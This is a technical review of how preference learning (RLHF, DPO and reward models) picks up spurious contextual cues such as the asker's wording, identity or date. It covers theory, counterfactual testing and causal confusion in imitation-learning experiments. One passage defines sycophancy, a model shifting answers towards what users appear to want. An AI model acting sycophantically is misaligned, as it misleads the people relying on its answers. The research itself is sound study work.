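# Spurious contextual cues in preference learning: who is asking, how they write and when

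## How models learn from preferences, and when a cue is spurious

Preference learning trains AI systems on people's choices. A person compares two answers to a request, or two robot behaviours, and picks the better one. Developers then adjust the system until it produces more of what people pick. Every choice has a context, which includes who asked, how they worded the request and when they made it. Sometimes the system comes to depend on these facts even though they only accompany the choice and do not cause it.

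Suppose, for example, that doctors and laypeople use the same medical assistant. Each user asks a question and picks the answer they prefer from two options, a way of collecting preference data that *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes as frequent in modern systems. Doctors mostly pick the technical answer and laypeople the plain one. A doctor might type "CKD stage 3, continue metformin?" where a layperson types "my kidneys aren't great, can I keep taking my diabetes pills?" The data doesn't record who is a doctor, but users who write in clinical terms mostly prefer technical answers. The model therefore learns to give technical answers to anyone who writes like a doctor, including a patient who has picked up the vocabulary over twenty years of illness, or a daughter copying a line from her father's discharge letter.

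### From imitation to preferences

A language model starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large base model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the name, then continues with other officeholders, stray dates and fragments of web pages. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant.

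Post-training usually begins with imitation. Developers collect good answers to sample questions and train the model to predict those answers piece by piece. For the medical assistant, these would be well-written replies to medical questions. From imitation alone, the model doesn't learn which of two acceptable replies a user would prefer.

Preference pairs carry that information. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same request and a label saying which one a person preferred. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score. The usual rule for connecting scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

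P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ turns their difference into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the technical answer 1.5 and the plain answer 0.5. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the user will choose the technical answer 73% of the time. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the user chose the technical answer and 1.31 if the user chose the plain one, and the larger penalty changes the scores more. Only the difference between the scores affects the prediction, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would also give 73%.

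Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model in place of the person. The policy, the model that answers, writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Training also penalizes the policy for moving far from its starting point. Christiano and colleagues turned people's pairwise choices into scores in this way in 2017, and the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats their work as the seminal work on RLHF.

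Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the score of an answer with

β · log( π(answer) / π_ref(answer) )

where π is the probability that the policy gives the answer, π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy from before the training gives it, and β sets how strongly the training holds the policy to that copy. An answer scores high if the policy has become more likely to write it. Lambert stresses that DPO is still learning a reward model, only an implicit one. A link between clinical wording and technical answers can enter by either route. With RLHF an auditor can look for it in the reward model before the policy has trained on any scores, while with DPO it goes straight into the policy.

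Preference training is now one part of post-training. Developers also run reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. In many popular preference datasets, a language model rather than a person chooses the preferred answer. Both practices make it harder to trace the finished assistant's habits back to human choices.

### Cues in the answer and cues in the context

The best-known unwanted cues in preference learning are features of the answer. Reward models often favour longer answers even when these are no more helpful, according to earlier work reviewed in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), and formatting can have a similar effect. A contextual cue is a fact about the situation in which a request is made, such as who is asking, how they write or what the date is. The rest of this report focuses on contextual cues and discusses answer cues only where they help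 explain the mechanism.

The Bradley-Terry formula treats the two kinds differently. One answer in a pair can be longer than the other, so length can directly raise one score above the other. But both answers respond to the same prompt, so if clinical wording in the prompt raised both scores by the same amount, the increase would cancel in the subtraction and the predicted choice would not change. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) make this point about adding a constant to every score under one prompt in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. A contextual cue can therefore affect the choice only by changing the gap between the answers' scores, which means changing which features of an answer earn a high score.

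In the medical example, the technical answer scores 1.5 and the plain one 0.5 under clinical wording, and the scores are reversed under everyday wording. The predicted share choosing the technical answer is therefore 73% under clinical wording and 27% under everyday wording. Averaging the scores over an equal number of both kinds of prompt gives 1.0 for each answer, which would suggest that the reward model favors neither. This makes contextual cues easy to miss, and finding one generally requires varying the context on purpose.

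Sycophancy means shifting an answer towards what the user has said or appears to want. It involves both a cue in the context, which is the user's stated opinion, and a cue in the answer, which is agreement with that opinion.

### What makes a cue spurious

A cue is spurious if it correlates with people's choices in the training data but should not change the choice. A practical test is whether the person's preference would change if only that cue changed. If the doctor retyped her question in everyday words, she would presumably still want the technical answer, because her medical training is why she wants it. Her wording is therefore spurious. Her medical training is not spurious, since it explains her preference, but it is a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both what she asks and what she prefers.

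When a model relies on the wording instead of the training, it has learned a correlate of the choice rather than its cause. Researchers call this causal confusion. It also occurs outside language. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes how learned rewards can depend on features that merely occur alongside the preferred behaviour, and then fail when the correlation disappears or reverses. This can happen even when nothing goes wrong as the model is trained. In *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) point out that a model should be expected to use spurious associations unless someone prevents it, since ignoring them would waste predictive information.

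The question about changing one fact follows the statistical definition, in which a spurious correlation is a non-causal one that arises by chance or from a third variable. Machine-learning researchers often mean something else. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed papers on the subject and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. They discuss a model that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, in a slightly different position at each hospital. Researchers may object that the token is irrelevant to the task (relevance), that the model will fail at a new hospital (generalizability), that no physician would diagnose this way (human-likeness) or that patients could come to harm (harmfulness).

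The causal definition does not fully settle whether a model should use a cue. Clinical wording can be useful even when it is a spurious cue, because it makes it more likely that the asker is a doctor. An assistant with no other information might do well to take account of it, at least until the mix of users changes. Some cues that pass the causal test are also objectionable. If some raters prefer simpler explanations when the asker is a woman, her sex does change their preference, but most people would still not want a model to learn that preference.

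Whether a fact is spurious also depends on the request. A person's sex matters when they ask about a drug whose recommended dose differs between women and men, but not when they ask how to solve a quadratic equation. Demir and colleagues accounted for this in their dataset of 2,582 counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ in only one feature, here race or gender. They labelled 1,737 pairs "invariant", meaning that both versions should get equivalent answers, as with requests for cooking instructions. Another 379 were "dependent", such as a request for notable female or male filmmakers, or a health question where the attribute alters the risk. For the remaining 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, they accepted either approach. They acknowledge that these labels are contestable value judgements.

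Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a related distinction between features of text. Punctuation is irrelevant to whether a film review is positive, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" correlates with negative reviews and can mislead a model that relies on it alone, but readers need it to understand a review, so training a model to ignore it would make the model worse. Similarly, a model that never responded to the asker's sex would pass every test of invariance (not changing when an irrelevant feature changes) but would fail on sensitivity (changing when a relevant one does) if someone asked about a dose that depends on sex.

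### Four conditions for saying that a model learned a cue from preferences

Someone who claims that a model learned a contextual cue from people's preferences needs to show four things:

1. Changing the cue alone changes the model's behaviour.
2. The change is larger than the one that any trivial edit would produce.
3. The change has a consistent direction.
4. The effect appears or grows during preference training.

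These conditions concern whether a model uses a cue and where that behaviour came from. They don't determine whether it should use the cue in a given request, which is the separate judgement described above.

Counterfactual pairs test whether a cue has any effect. Doctors ask about different things than other people do, so the fact that they receive more technical answers doesn't show that the cue matters. The tester has to keep the question the same and change only the cue. Text edits never do this perfectly. Replacing "male" with "female" changes the patient's sex, but it also changes the wording, and a language model may react to the wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call such an edit a compound treatment because it changes both the fact of interest and the words that express it.

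In one study using 919 medical exam questions, swapping the patient's gender changed a model's answer 14.9% of the time, while paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender did so 14.1% of the time. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first is not, on its own, evidence of gender bias. A cue's effect has to exceed the model's baseline sensitivity, which is how much its output changes under any trivial edit.

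The comparison edit should alter about as much text as the cue does, because larger edits change a model's answers more often. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of reworded text from 5% to 60%, the rate of changed answers to one triage question rose from 6% to 14%. Running the same prompt repeatedly is a weaker check, because it captures only the randomness of the model's sampling. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed effects beyond that randomness, but 12 of those 14 were no longer significant when compared with a paraphrase. A paraphrase can also shift the meaning slightly, which makes a cue's effect harder to detect. A cue that shows no significant effect in this comparison may still have one that the test cannot separate from the model's general sensitivity to edits.

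Direction helps to separate a learned cue from noise. If clinical wording pushed answers towards the technical in half the cases and towards the plain in the other half, it would be hard to say what the model had learned. Testers can make the swap both ways, code one direction as +1 and the other as −1, and estimate the average signed shift by regression. Yang and colleagues did this with short biographies, asking a model whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. Yet changing a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a clear directional effect that a count of flipped answers nearly misses. (Log-odds are the same scale as the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula, where a shift of 0.5 would turn an even choice into roughly 62 to 38.)

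A consistent effect can still be tiny. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) studied language models that fill in surveys as simulated people. The researchers changed one field of a profile, such as gender or education, and gave each resulting shift a positive or negative sign based on the direction of the swap. One of their measures divides the average shift by its spread across respondents. A model that shifts every respondent by the same tiny amount scores very high on this measure, so they also compared the shift with the spread of answers among 263 real people.

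None of this shows where the effect came from. A base model is trained on a lot of text that doctors wrote for other doctors, so it may respond to clinical wording with technical answers even before preference training. To attribute the effect to preference training, researchers have to test the model before and after that stage. Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on prompts that mention no people, then trained it against a reward model. They measured demographic differences every 100 steps during this second stage and saw them grow. Ideally, researchers would also measure the baseline at each stage, since training may change how a model reacts to edits in general.

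Researchers who build their own training data can also introduce the correlation deliberately. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* describes an experiment with an adjustable setting for how often the type of prompt matches what the user wants. At 1.0 the two always match, and at 0.5 the prompt type doesn't help predict what the user wants. If the model relies more on the cue as the setting increases, the correlation in the data is the likely cause.

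| Kind of study | Which conditions it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Counting how often a cue accompanies a choice in a preference dataset | None directly | Whether any model picked up the association |
| Counterfactual pairs on a reward model | Effect, baseline and direction, for scores | Whether the policy's behaviour follows the scores |
| Counterfactual pairs on a finished policy | Effect, baseline and direction | Which stage of training produced the effect |
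| The same pairs at several training stages | All four | Which property of the preference data is responsible |
| Training on data with a planted correlation | All four, within the experiment | Whether ordinary preference data contain so strong a correlation |
| Retraining to remove a cue | Effect, baseline and direction, before and after | Where the cue came from |

Reward models are a partial exception on the question of origin, because they train on preference pairs. But developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on web text and demonstrations, so a tendency in its scores may come from that earlier training.

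## Theory: why preference data can confuse a reason with its correlate

A preference pair records what one person chose on one occasion. Developers want a reward model to predict choices nobody has made yet, such as what a layperson would pick after asking a question in clinical terms. That is a causal question, and recorded choices are enough to answer it only under certain conditions. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar work out these conditions and explain why ordinary data collection tends to violate them.

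### Choices as potential outcomes

Their framework comes from the statistics of experiments. In a drug trial, each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without it, and the researcher only ever sees one of them. In preference learning, the treatment is a prompt x together with two answers, y and y′. Each person has a potential choice L(x; y, y′) for every combination of texts they might have seen, and the dataset contains their choice for one combination or a handful. Three assumptions let a researcher estimate the rest:

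- Consistency: the recorded choice is the person's potential choice for the texts they saw.
- Unconfoundedness: people's potential choices are statistically independent of which texts they happened to see.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of occurring, and none is certain.

Together these give

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

The left side is the share of the whole population that would choose y over y′ if everyone saw these texts. The right side is the share among people who actually saw them. Positivity ensures that some people saw the texts, unconfoundedness makes those people representative of the population, and consistency means that their recorded choices match the ones they would make if everyone saw the texts.

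A researcher could ensure unconfoundedness by randomly assigning prompts to a representative group. Many systems instead ask users to rate answers to their own prompts, which makes all three assumptions harder to satisfy.

Unconfoundedness fails because the prompt depends on the person. In the medical example, the people who see answers to clinically worded questions are mostly doctors, so their choices are a poor guide to what a layperson would pick when shown the same answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call such a confounder C. The remedy is to estimate choices separately for each value of C, here for doctors and for laypeople, but this requires a record of who belongs to which group. Assigning prompts at random would also remove the confounding, but doctors and laypeople would still prefer different answers, and an average over both groups might suit neither.

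Positivity can't be met literally for language, because most prompts occur only once. The paper therefore assumes that a limited set of underlying features, such as topic, tone and accuracy, determines how people value an answer, so that only every combination of features has to occur. Even this weaker condition is hard to meet, because questions about work tend to get formal answers and informal ones hardly appear. Once the analysis separates users by C, the combinations have to occur within each group. The dataset then needs laypeople who write like doctors and doctors who write like laypeople, who are the users it has fewest of.

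The paper covers consistency in less detail, but self-written prompts make that assumption harder to satisfy too. A user who types "can I keep taking my diabetes pills?" knows their own test results and judges the answers with those in mind. Two users can type the same words in different circumstances, and the dataset will record them as having received the same treatment.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

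To study scarce combinations of features, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose answers are scored from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated preferences with a known rule that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, and they hid the scores from the reward model. They built training sets of 15,000 pairs in which the correlation between the two features was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9.

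As the correlation in the training set rose from zero to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Even the model trained without a correlation did 4.8 points worse on these pairs, and the correlation roughly doubled that gap to 9.8 points. In the unmodified dataset the two features correlate at 0.63, well within the range where accuracy on these pairs suffers.

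Only pairs in which the features conflict show how much each one counts. If the features are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50% at zero correlation and 14% at 0.9. Because some conflicting pairs remain even when the correlation is strong, the paper classes this failure as statistical, and a large enough dataset would fix it.

In the other experiment, on confounding, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often the type of prompt matched what the user wanted. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, people judging helpfulness wrote ordinary requests, while people judging harmlessness wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour, so the type of prompt indicates the rater's objective. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added synthetic labels for what each group would have chosen on the other group's prompts. Kobalczyk and van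 der Schaar took the mismatched examples in their training sets of 30,000 from this added data. They gave each reward model the objective but not the prompt type, then tested it on matched and mismatched examples.

Their base model in the table is a reward model that takes the objective as an extra input, not the kind of base model that developers start from. The adversarial model has a separate output for each objective and a second network that predicts the objective from the model's internal representation. Training penalises the representation when the prediction is correct.

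| Training examples where prompt type matched objective | Base, matched test | Base, mismatched test | Adversarial, matched test | Adversarial, mismatched test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 58.4% | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

With no mismatched examples in training, every model's accuracy on them was close to chance. That alone doesn't prove the models relied on the prompt type. They had never seen anyone judge the helpfulness of an answer to a harmful prompt, so they may just have extrapolated badly. The penalty for encoding the prompt type provides better evidence. Compared with a model that had separate outputs but no penalty, the model with the penalty scored 0.8 points higher on mismatched examples when prompt type and objective were unrelated, and 2.6 points higher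 when they matched 90% of the time. The penalty helped most where the prompt type was most misleading, as long as training included some mismatched examples. The experiment is still an easy case, since real datasets rarely record what a rater was trying to judge.

### A prompt-only term cancels

In the Bradley-Terry formula, anything that raises both answers' scores equally cancels. In symbols, a score has a part that depends on the prompt alone and a part that also depends on the answer:

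r(x, y) = g(x) + h(x, y)

Only h(x, y) affects the predicted choice, so the asker's identity, the prompt's wording and the date affect it only by changing how much a feature of the answer is worth.

Two askers and two answers are enough to see this. Suppose 80% of doctors prefer the technical answer and 80% of laypeople the plain one. Doctors write 90% of the clinically worded prompts and 10% of the everyday ones. The dataset doesn't record profession, so what the reward model can learn is that the technical answer wins 74% of the time under clinical wording (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and 26% of the time under everyday wording. These scores fit the data:

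| Prompt | Technical answer | Plain answer | Gap | Predicted share choosing technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical wording | 4.05 | 3.00 | +1.05 | 74% |
| Everyday wording | −1.05 | 0.00 | −1.05 | 26% |

Every answer to the clinical prompt would earn the same bonus of 3 for the prompt's wording, so the bonus changes neither the gap between the two answers nor what the policy would learn. But the reversal of the gap does affect the policy. A layperson who writes in clinical terms gets a gap of +1.05, although laypeople's choices imply a gap of about −1.39.

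Training cannot determine g(x), the part of the score that depends only on the prompt, so when an auditor scores the same answer for two askers, the difference between the raw scores is partly arbitrary. It is safer to measure the gap between two answers' scores for each asker and compare those gaps. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that prompt features rarely act through g(x) alone. For example, the ideal length is shorter for a summary than for creative writing, so the value of brevity depends on the task.

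### How a correlated feature gains weight

The examples so far show that a model can pick up a correlate. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) derive how much weight the correlate receives. They study DPO with a log-linear policy, a simplified model in which the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(θ · φ(x, y)). Here φ(x, y) is a list of numerical features of the prompt x and answer y, and θ holds one weight per feature. Some features are causal, meaning they determine how good an answer is, and the rest are spurious.

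DPO then depends on the data only through Δφ, the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's. A feature of the prompt alone is the same for both answers, so it again cancels in every pair. A contextual cue can therefore affect training only in combination with a feature of the answer, such as "technical answer to a clinically worded prompt".

Write θ̃ for the change in weights from the frozen starting copy. The loss on one pair is −log σ(β θ̃ · Δφ), and its slope is −β(1 − σ(β θ̃ · Δφ)) Δφ. As long as the score differences stay small, σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4, with an error under 0.02 for z between −1 and 1. Averaging the slope over all pairs gives

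−(β/2) μ + (β²/4) Σ θ̃

where μ is the average of Δφ and Σ is the table of average products of its entries. Training settles where the slope is zero:

Σ θ̃ = (2/β) μ

With one causal feature c and one spurious feature s, each with an average squared difference of 1, and with correlation ρ between them, the solution is

β θ̃_s = 2(μ_s − ρ μ_c) / (1 − ρ²)

β θ̃_c = 2(μ_c − ρ μ_s) / (1 − ρ²)

Moya and colleagues call the part that contains μ_s "mean bias", because the cue gains weight when preferred answers have more of it than rejected ones. They call the part that contains μ_c "correlation leakage", since the cue takes on weight that belongs to the cause when the two are correlated. They prove that if either μ_s or the correlation is nonzero, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, even with unlimited data.

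Take a correlation of 0.3 and a causal mean of 0.10, and vary how much more of the cue the preferred answers have:

| Spurious mean μ_s | β θ̃_s | β θ̃_c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0 | −0.07 | 0.22 |

In the top row, mean bias contributes 0.176 and leakage contributes −0.066. An answer with one extra unit of the cue and no other advantage is predicted to win 53% of comparisons.

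When the cue and the cause correlate positively and people favour the cause, leakage lowers the cue's weight, although the name suggests that the correlation would raise it along with the cause's. In the bottom row, preferred answers have no more of the cue than rejected ones, but the cue's correlation with something people like should have given them more. The fit accounts for this by giving the cue a negative weight, as if people mildly disliked it.

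### Why more data of the same kind does not help

None of these weights depends on the number of pairs. A larger sample brings the trained weights closer to the solution for the training distribution, including its weight on the cue. Moya and colleagues divide the shortfall after deployment into an estimation term and a shift term. The estimation term comes from having a finite sample and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. The shift term is the difference between the best weights for the new situation and the best weights for the old one, so collecting more pairs from the old situation does not change it.

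The weight on the cue does no harm while the cue keeps its relation to people's choices. In the example with a spurious mean of 0.08, the average score gap in favour of the preferred answer is 0.167 × 0.10 + 0.110 × 0.08, or about 0.025. If the cue's mean reverses to −0.08 after deployment and nothing else changes, the average gap drops to 0.008, a loss of about two thirds. Training on more pairs from the original users would not restore it.

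However, the shift term measures more than reliance on the cue. Its benchmark is the policy that would do best in the new situation. If the cue predicts choices there in the opposite direction, that policy gives it a negative weight, so a model that ignored the cue could still fall short of the benchmark.

The UltraFeedback result is consistent with this. Both features in that case were reasons for the choice, and more pairs would have helped the model tell their effects apart. Here the model already fits the training distribution exactly, and only pairs with a different relation between cue and choice would change the fit.

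### When the two channels cancel

The spurious weight of exactly zero in the middle row of the table need not be a coincidence, though Moya and colleagues treat it as one. "Generically" in their theorem means outside a set of cases with measure zero, so μ and Σ picked at random would have no chance of producing the exact cancellation. But both come from the same raters judging the same pairs, and the way raters choose can tie one to the other.

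Suppose raters respond only to the causal feature, with weight w. Let d_c and d_s be the differences between answers A and B in the causal and spurious features before anyone has chosen. For small differences, a rater picks A with probability 1/2 + w d_c/4. Averaging the winner's advantage over all pairs gives

μ_c = w/2 and μ_s = ρ w/2

so that μ_s = ρ μ_c, which is precisely the condition for cancellation. With w = 0.20 and a correlation of 0.3, the means are 0.10 and 0.03. The fit returns a causal weight of 0.20, which is what the raters used, and gives the cue nothing.

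The result holds without the small-difference approximation. DPO with a log-linear policy is a form of logistic regression. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula and respond only to causal features, and the model has access to all of those features, then the model can learn the raters' rule. With unlimited data, logistic regression recovers that rule, provided that no feature is an exact combination of the others, so even a cue strongly correlated with the cause can end up with no weight.

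Moya and colleagues themselves assume that changing a spurious feature while holding the causal ones fixed leaves people's preferences unchanged. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, ask for a similar invariance in the reward model. If raters' preferences are invariant in this way, the exception to the theorem is the ordinary case for a correctly specified model. The theorem is valid for freely chosen μ and Σ, and its proof does not need the Bradley-Terry formula, but it does not establish that a cue gets weight just because it correlates with a reason.

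A weight of zero on the cue means that the preference stage did not change how the model responds to it, so the model keeps any habit the starting copy already had.

### What does produce spurious weight

The simplest way the cancellation could fail is that raters respond to the cue. If they gave the cue a weight of 0.11 and the cause 0.17, the spurious mean would be 0.08, and the model would be reproducing their rule faithfully. By the causal definition, such a cue is not spurious. Raters respond to the cue in the main linear simulations by Moya and colleagues, where the simulated choice depends on all the feature differences, including the spurious ones. In another version, they draw the feature differences directly from a distribution with a nonzero mean, without simulating a rater. This shows that the formula is right but doesn't explain how real choices would come to have those statistics.

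A missing or badly measured cause has the same effect. Suppose raters care only about quality, and the model has only an imperfect measure of quality, which correlates with it at 0.61. The cue correlates with quality at 0.49, and the errors in the measure and the cue are unrelated. The measure and the cue then correlate at 0.3, and the means are 0.10 and 0.08. These statistics are the same as before, though here the raters ignore the cue. The cue gains weight because it contains information about quality that the measure lacks. Nobody could tell from the fitted weights which of the two processes produced the data.

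The neural-network simulation in the same paper relies on this mechanism. A hidden quality variable determines the choices, and the network's input combines ten noisy causal features with ten correlated spurious ones and a shortcut. The causal features have a noise level of 1.0, equal to the spread of quality, while the shortcut has a noise level of 0.15 and responds to quality six times as strongly. The shortcut is by far the cleanest measure of quality, so using it helps a network predict choices. When the researchers reversed the spurious correlations, accuracy fell to about 25% and stayed near that level as the training set grew to 128,000 pairs.

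When a spurious cue always appears with a cause, preference data can't be used to tell them apart. In a small reward-learning simulation with five items, the spurious feature is present exactly when one of the causal features is. Every way of dividing the weight between the two features fits the data equally well, so the theorem's requirement that Σ be invertible fails. Training that starts both weights at zero moves them by the same amount, so they end up equal. The paper's language-model experiment comes close to this case. A model chooses between hotels whose attributes, such as lobby size and building age, are set directly from each hotel's true value, with a correlation of 0.99. Accuracy dropped from 92% to 64% when that relation was reversed.

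Training that stops short of the optimum can also leave weight on a cue. The first steps move each weight in proportion to the mean of its feature, so a cue with a mean of 0.03 gains weight at once even if its weight at the optimum is zero. In the worked example, β θ̃_s climbs to about 0.02 before it returns to zero. Moya and colleagues ran one simulation in which raters responded only to causal features that correlated with the spurious ones, a case where the channels should cancel. Over 15,000 steps on 10,000 pairs, the spurious weights overshot the predicted size, then drifted down, but were still above it at the end. The researchers attribute the difference to scores that had grown too large for the approximation. Weights still on their way to zero would also decline slowly.

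Limits on the size of the weights have a similar effect, because two correlated features can produce nearly the same scores with smaller weights than one feature alone. The paper's listed settings for its runs on shifted data are raters who respond only to causal features, a correlation of 0.75 and a cap of 1 on the length of the weight vector. The cap may explain some of the reliance on the cue in those runs. If the spurious features are simply noisy copies of the causal ones, the cap would not explain all of that reliance, because a cap alone should leave accuracy on the reversed data above chance, and accuracy ended just below chance.

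A missing cause is probably the most common of these sources for contextual cues, because datasets seldom record who the rater is. In the medical example, recording the rater's profession would let the model use it directly. Without that record, a researcher can show the same rater the same two answers under a reworded prompt, to test whether the rater responds to the wording or just tends to write that way. Moya and colleagues instead propose tie training, which adds pairs of equally good answers with random labels, so that the cue varies while the reason for choosing stays the same.

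## Experiments with simulated robots, games and driving

In a simulator, researchers write the true reward themselves, for example as the distance between a robot's fingertip and its target. They can hide this reward from the learner, train on demonstrations or preferences, and then use it to measure how much a misleading cue lowered the learner's performance. The error in a reward model's scores is harder to measure for answers to medical questions, because nobody knows their true value. The early simulator experiments, from 2019 on, used demonstrations, and a systematic study of preference pairs followed in 2022.

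### More information, worse driving

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict an expert's action in each situation, much as the first stage of post-training does with sample answers. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates how this can fail with a car whose camera sees both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes, so a policy can predict most of the recorded braking from the light alone. On the road, that policy doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because only braking turns the light on. The same network drives well if it is trained with the dashboard covered, because it then has to learn from the pedestrian instead.

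To test this, they gave policies the expert's previous action as an extra input. They used MountainCar (a car that has to climb a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. The comparison policies had the same architecture and demonstrations but didn't see the previous action. In the Atari games they saw the original images, and in MountainCar and Hopper they received random noise instead, as a baseline for the effect of an extra input that carries no information.

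All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Policies that did not see the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had the lower error on held-out demonstrations but scored worse when it played.

For a more realistic case, de Haan and colleagues cite results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received the car's past positions and the other did not:

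| Policy | Validation perplexity (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Adding a history of positions made the recorded driving easier to predict but cut the distance driven by 46%. The pattern is the same as in Pong, but the evidence is weaker because a history of positions contains much more than the previous action, and nobody varied the previous action separately.

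### Searching for the causes of an expert's actions

The remedy in the 2019 paper is to find out which inputs cause the expert's actions and blank out the rest. With n inputs, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are 2^n candidate causal graphs. For 30 inputs that is more than a billion, far too many to train a policy for each. The researchers therefore trained one network for all of them:

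π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

X is the list of inputs, and G is a list of ones and zeros with a one for each supposed cause. Multiplying the two element by element (⊙) sets the other inputs to zero. The network also receives G, which marks the missing inputs. Training draws a new G at random each time, which produces a single network that can act under any candidate graph.

The next step is to choose among the graphs, which recorded demonstrations alone can't do. One way is to execute the policies:

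1. Draw a graph G, run its policy for a whole episode and record the total reward.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the total reward from G, which gives each input a weight.
3. Draw the next graph with probability proportional to exp(w · G), where w is the list of weights, so that inputs that seem to help appear more often.
4. After enough episodes, keep the most probable graph.

If policies that use the brake light keep crashing, the light's weight falls and it drops out of the graphs. The other way to choose among graphs is to query the expert. The researchers run a mixture of the policies to collect situations, pick those where the policies' actions differ most, and ask the expert what to do there. They then favour the graphs whose policies match the expert's answers.

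In MountainCar and Hopper, execution identified the correct causes and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. Expert queries also found the correct causes and needed far fewer answers than DAgger, a standard method in which an expert repeatedly labels the situations a policy gets into. DAgger took hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to earn similar rewards. In the Atari games, another network first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Execution then recovered the lost performance in Pong and UpNDown, but expert queries did not work.

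The method also depends on inputs that represent the cause and the cue separately. Mixing MountainCar's three inputs by a fixed rotation lowered the reward from −137 to −145 with execution and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Text is closer to the mixed case, because no single word encodes the asker's profession.

Both kinds of intervention need something beyond the recordings, either a reward signal or an available expert. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, need only the ability to set the starting state. They randomise it, let the expert act, and mask an input if no part of the state is statistically related both to that input and to the expert's next few actions. They prove that this never masks a true cause under certain assumptions. One of these is that spurious information never influences the expert, which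 is often in question for human raters.

### The copycat problem

In a recording of an expert driver, a car waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's last action predicts every action in this recording correctly except the switch from brake to throttle. When the policy drives, it never leaves the light. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can infer the last action from its observations. Two consecutive video frames are often enough to infer that action.

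They looked for it in six simulated robots by training a small network to predict each action from the previous nine actions alone. In all six, the cloned policy was more predictable than the expert it had learned from. The cloned policy's prediction error was about 8 times lower for Hopper and 38 times lower for a simulated humanoid. Some cloned policies for Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, never started moving. Smooth movement could also make a policy predictable, but the more predictable policies earned the smallest share of the expert's reward.

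Wen and colleagues address this with an adversarial penalty like the one Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used against prompt type, but they apply it to the previous action. Successive actions share causes, so removing all information about the previous action from the representation would also remove information that the policy needs. They therefore also give the correct current action to the network that guesses the previous one. The penalty then applies only to what the representation reveals about the previous action beyond what the current action already reveals.

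### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

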